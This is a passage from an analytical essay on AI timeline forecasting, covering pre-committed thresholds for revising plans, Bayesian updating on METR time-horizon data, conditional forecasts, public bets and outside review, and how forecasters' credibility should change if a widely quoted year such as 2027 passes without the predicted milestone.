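AI's success in mathematics may be weak evidence about other work, but then its earlier failure to produce a theorem was equally weak evidence. A sceptic who cited that failure should therefore withdraw the argument as well as discount the new success. Someone who doubted test scores all along, as Erdil did, has no such argument to withdraw and can consistently give the success little weight.

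The essay also argued that near-total automation of remote work seemed premature when agents regularly failed to book a return flight. Success at booking flights should therefore make it seem somewhat less premature. A sceptic who would then ask for a month-long project should say so before the agents succeed, and should say how much completing that project would shorten their timelines.

One reader did something like this in the comments, writing that it seemed increasingly plausible that AI would master the hardest tier of FrontierMath while remaining nowhere near revolutionising pure mathematics. They said they were posting this publicly so they could revisit it if they were wrong. AI has since mastered that tier, and the wave of solved problems makes the rest of the prediction hard to defend. But because the prediction didn't include a number, "revolutionising" is still vague enough to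 argue about.

### RAND's triggers and the missing direction

Both of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for revising long-timeline plans leave room for dispute. The first, AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, doesn't specify a success rate. Agents now succeed about half the time on tasks of one working week, and at the November growth rate they would do the same on two-week tasks in under four months. If "completing" a project means succeeding 80% of the time, the trigger is about 16 months away, roughly a year later.

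The second trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, has a similar gap. OpenAI's 46% figure is a success rate on tasks of one length at one company. If it rose to 51%, somebody would still have to decide whether AI had automated more than half of AI research.

Triggers for slower progress need the same details. RAND's table of indicators has a column headed "What Progress Would Signal", though some entries could also help identify a stall. Newman's description of a slow path and the bets in *Five Hinge‑Questions* are closer to such triggers, because they describe observations that would favour long timelines. The estimates from the regular comparison of events with *AI 2027* can also rise or fall. They put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February and about 75% in July. But none of these sources commits a named organisation to changing its plan by a certain date.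 Some organisations may have made such commitments privately, since publishing a condition for abandoning a plan could unsettle staff and donors.

### A complete threshold

The following draft is for an organisation that gives short timelines a 60% chance and has the break-even points of the earlier example.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Measure | Doubling time of the 50% time horizon, fitted only to leading models released in the period |
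| Source | METR's published results, with the Epoch Capabilities Index as a check |
| Value | A doubling time of 11 months or longer, and a rise of less than 8 points in the index |
| Period | January to December 2027, with at least seven leading models from at least two companies |
| Persistence | The doubling time is still 11 months or longer after adding the leading models that METR tests by the end of March 2028 |
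| Exclusions | No reading if the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail, if companies hold leading models back for six months longer than before, or if an industry-wide pause occurs |
| Resulting action | Direct new grants and hires to work that takes five years or more, and leave existing teams in place |
| Decision-maker | The research director, after an outside statistician has checked the calculation; any departure from the default needs a written reason to the board within 30 days |
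| Expiry date | 30 June 2028, or earlier if METR retires the suite |

The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026, so the draft requires its growth to have roughly halved. This guards against mistaking a stretch of unusually hard tasks for a general slowdown. The exclusions produce a missing reading, which the organisation should not count as evidence for either side. The expiry date prevents the organisation from using an old threshold after its measure has lost its meaning, and requires somebody to write a new one.

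The organisation should also record how likely it thinks the result is under long and short timelines. Suppose it gives the threshold a 20% chance of being met if timelines are long and 5% if they are short. Meeting the threshold would then lower the probability of short timelines from 60% to 27%, enough to redirect new commitments but not to move existing staff. If the threshold is not met, the probability would rise to 64%.

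That likelihood ratio of 4 is lower than the 5 suggested earlier for a confirmed 11-month doubling time, because one year of data leaves the true rate uncertain. With seven models and results accurate to within a factor of two, a measured doubling time of 11 months is almost four standard errors from the present 3.6 months but only about one from seven months. That measurement would therefore be strong evidence that growth had slowed, but much weaker evidence of how much it had slowed.

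The action in the table would be wrong for some other organisations. If an organisation had raised its estimate to 75% after METR's assessment, the result that triggers the action would lower that estimate only to 43%, which is still too high to justify redirecting anything. That organisation should reserve the action for a combination of signposts, or admit that no plausible result from this measure would change its plan next year.

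### Likelihoods and conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of transformative AI by 2031 if growth in time horizons slows in 2027. Asking for several linked forecasts can reveal beliefs that a single forecast would miss. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this because most people, including experts, find it hard to express their beliefs as probabilities.

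For example, a planner might give an estimate of 60% now, 27% if the drafted threshold is met and 60% if it is not. These estimates are inconsistent, because with an 11% chance that the threshold is met, the weighted average of the last two is 56% rather than the current 60%. Either the current estimate should be lower, or a year without a slowdown should raise it.

Conditional forecasts also show which questions are worth tracking. On average, the signpost with the 30% and 10% chances would move the 60% planner's estimate up or down by 9.6 percentage points. The fall in AI share prices from the earlier example, with chances of 30% and 25%, would move it by only 2.4, so monitoring the first signpost is about four times as informative.

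The Forecasting Research Institute used a related measure to compare questions about AI in *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views. Eight superforecasters then estimated how informative the answers would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. In August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened public forecasting on ten questions linked to the project.

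This result shows what eight people expected to learn, and they might react differently to the real answers. The outcome they considered was extinction, so the best questions about timelines may be different. But the study still suggests that asking experts what would change their minds produces better signposts than collecting the questions that attract the most attention.

Agreeing on good questions may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and tried to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their views closer. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found would, in expectation, close only about 5% of that gap. Fixing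 thresholds together can therefore make a disagreement easier to follow without settling it, and an organisation should not wait for its critics to agree before acting on its own threshold.

Forecasters can also state in advance how a result would affect their confidence. A member of the AI Futures Project, when asked how a year of new data would change their confidence, said they would probably become slightly more confident if timelines seemed shorter or unchanged, and might become less confident if timelines seemed longer. A later median would spread the probability over more years, in which they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. On that view, an organisation that sees signs of longer timelines should widen its range of dates as well as move its median later.

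### Bets and outside review

A public bet fixes a measure and a date, and gives someone else a reason to enforce both. *Five Hinge‑Questions* proposes several, and a reader turned five of its tests into questions on the prediction site Manifold. One bet concerns yearly revenue per Nvidia H100 chip, which was about $10,000 when the essay appeared. Revenue above $100,000 by the end of 2027 would support the short-timeline side, and revenue still near $10,000 would support the sceptics.

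In the spending bet, a clear rule can award the point to the wrong side. The short-timeline side wins a point if Nvidia's data centre revenue and the combined AI investment of the big technology companies have both doubled in the year to the fourth quarter of 2026. Otherwise, the result counts as evidence that growth is levelling off. Yet if the big companies' capital spending kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 84% a year, it would miss the target despite being on course to multiply sixfold in three years.

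Another proposed test would count a fourfold cut in the time needed for equally large training runs as proof that better software alone was speeding up AI. A commenter pointed out that a company could make the same cut by using more chips at once. The exchange is a good reason to let opponents read a threshold before it takes effect, because they are most likely to notice what else could satisfy it.

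Paying for criticism can uncover larger problems. The AI Futures Project offered a bounty for critiques of its 2025 model and paid two outside critics $500 each. Correcting the flaws they found, along with a few smaller changes by the project itself, moved one version's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The change was large enough to alter some plans, even though no new evidence about AI had arrived.

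Reviewers who share the forecasters' outlook may miss the same errors, so Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test influential models routinely. A small safety organisation can get some of this independence by asking someone with long timelines to check its threshold, and someone outside its funding chain to decide whether AI progress has met it.

### When a widely quoted year passes

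People pay more attention to named years than to thresholds. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* observes that most people treat a predicted year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Ord expected some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction when its authors meant it as an important illustration.

The exposure has grown since then. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, includes 2027 in the prediction itself.

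A miss should reduce their credibility somewhat, by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives the milestone a 65% chance in 2027 while the other gives it 20%. If the milestone doesn't arrive that year, the first forecaster's share of the observer's trust should fall from 50% to about 30%. That is a real loss, but it is far from showing that the first forecaster's view was worthless. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, the group's forecasts of 35–65% before 2028 are so close to even that a miss would reveal much less.

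The condition about deliberate slowdowns could cause disputes. If companies pause for several months in 2027, the forecast will not have had a fair test, but critics may see the pause as an excuse. The forecasters could avoid much of that argument by saying now how long a pause must last, and at how many companies, to count. It would help to say whether OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September qualifies.

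Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts influence funding, recruitment and regulation. If a forecast for 2027 helped bring about a pause, the predicted events might not happen that year. It would be hard to prove afterwards that the forecast had contributed, so the forecasters might lose credibility even though their warning had worked.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. An organisation that has raised money or recruited staff on the basis of a 2027 timeline should publish its fallback before the end of that year, because one first published in January 2028 would look like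 an excuse.
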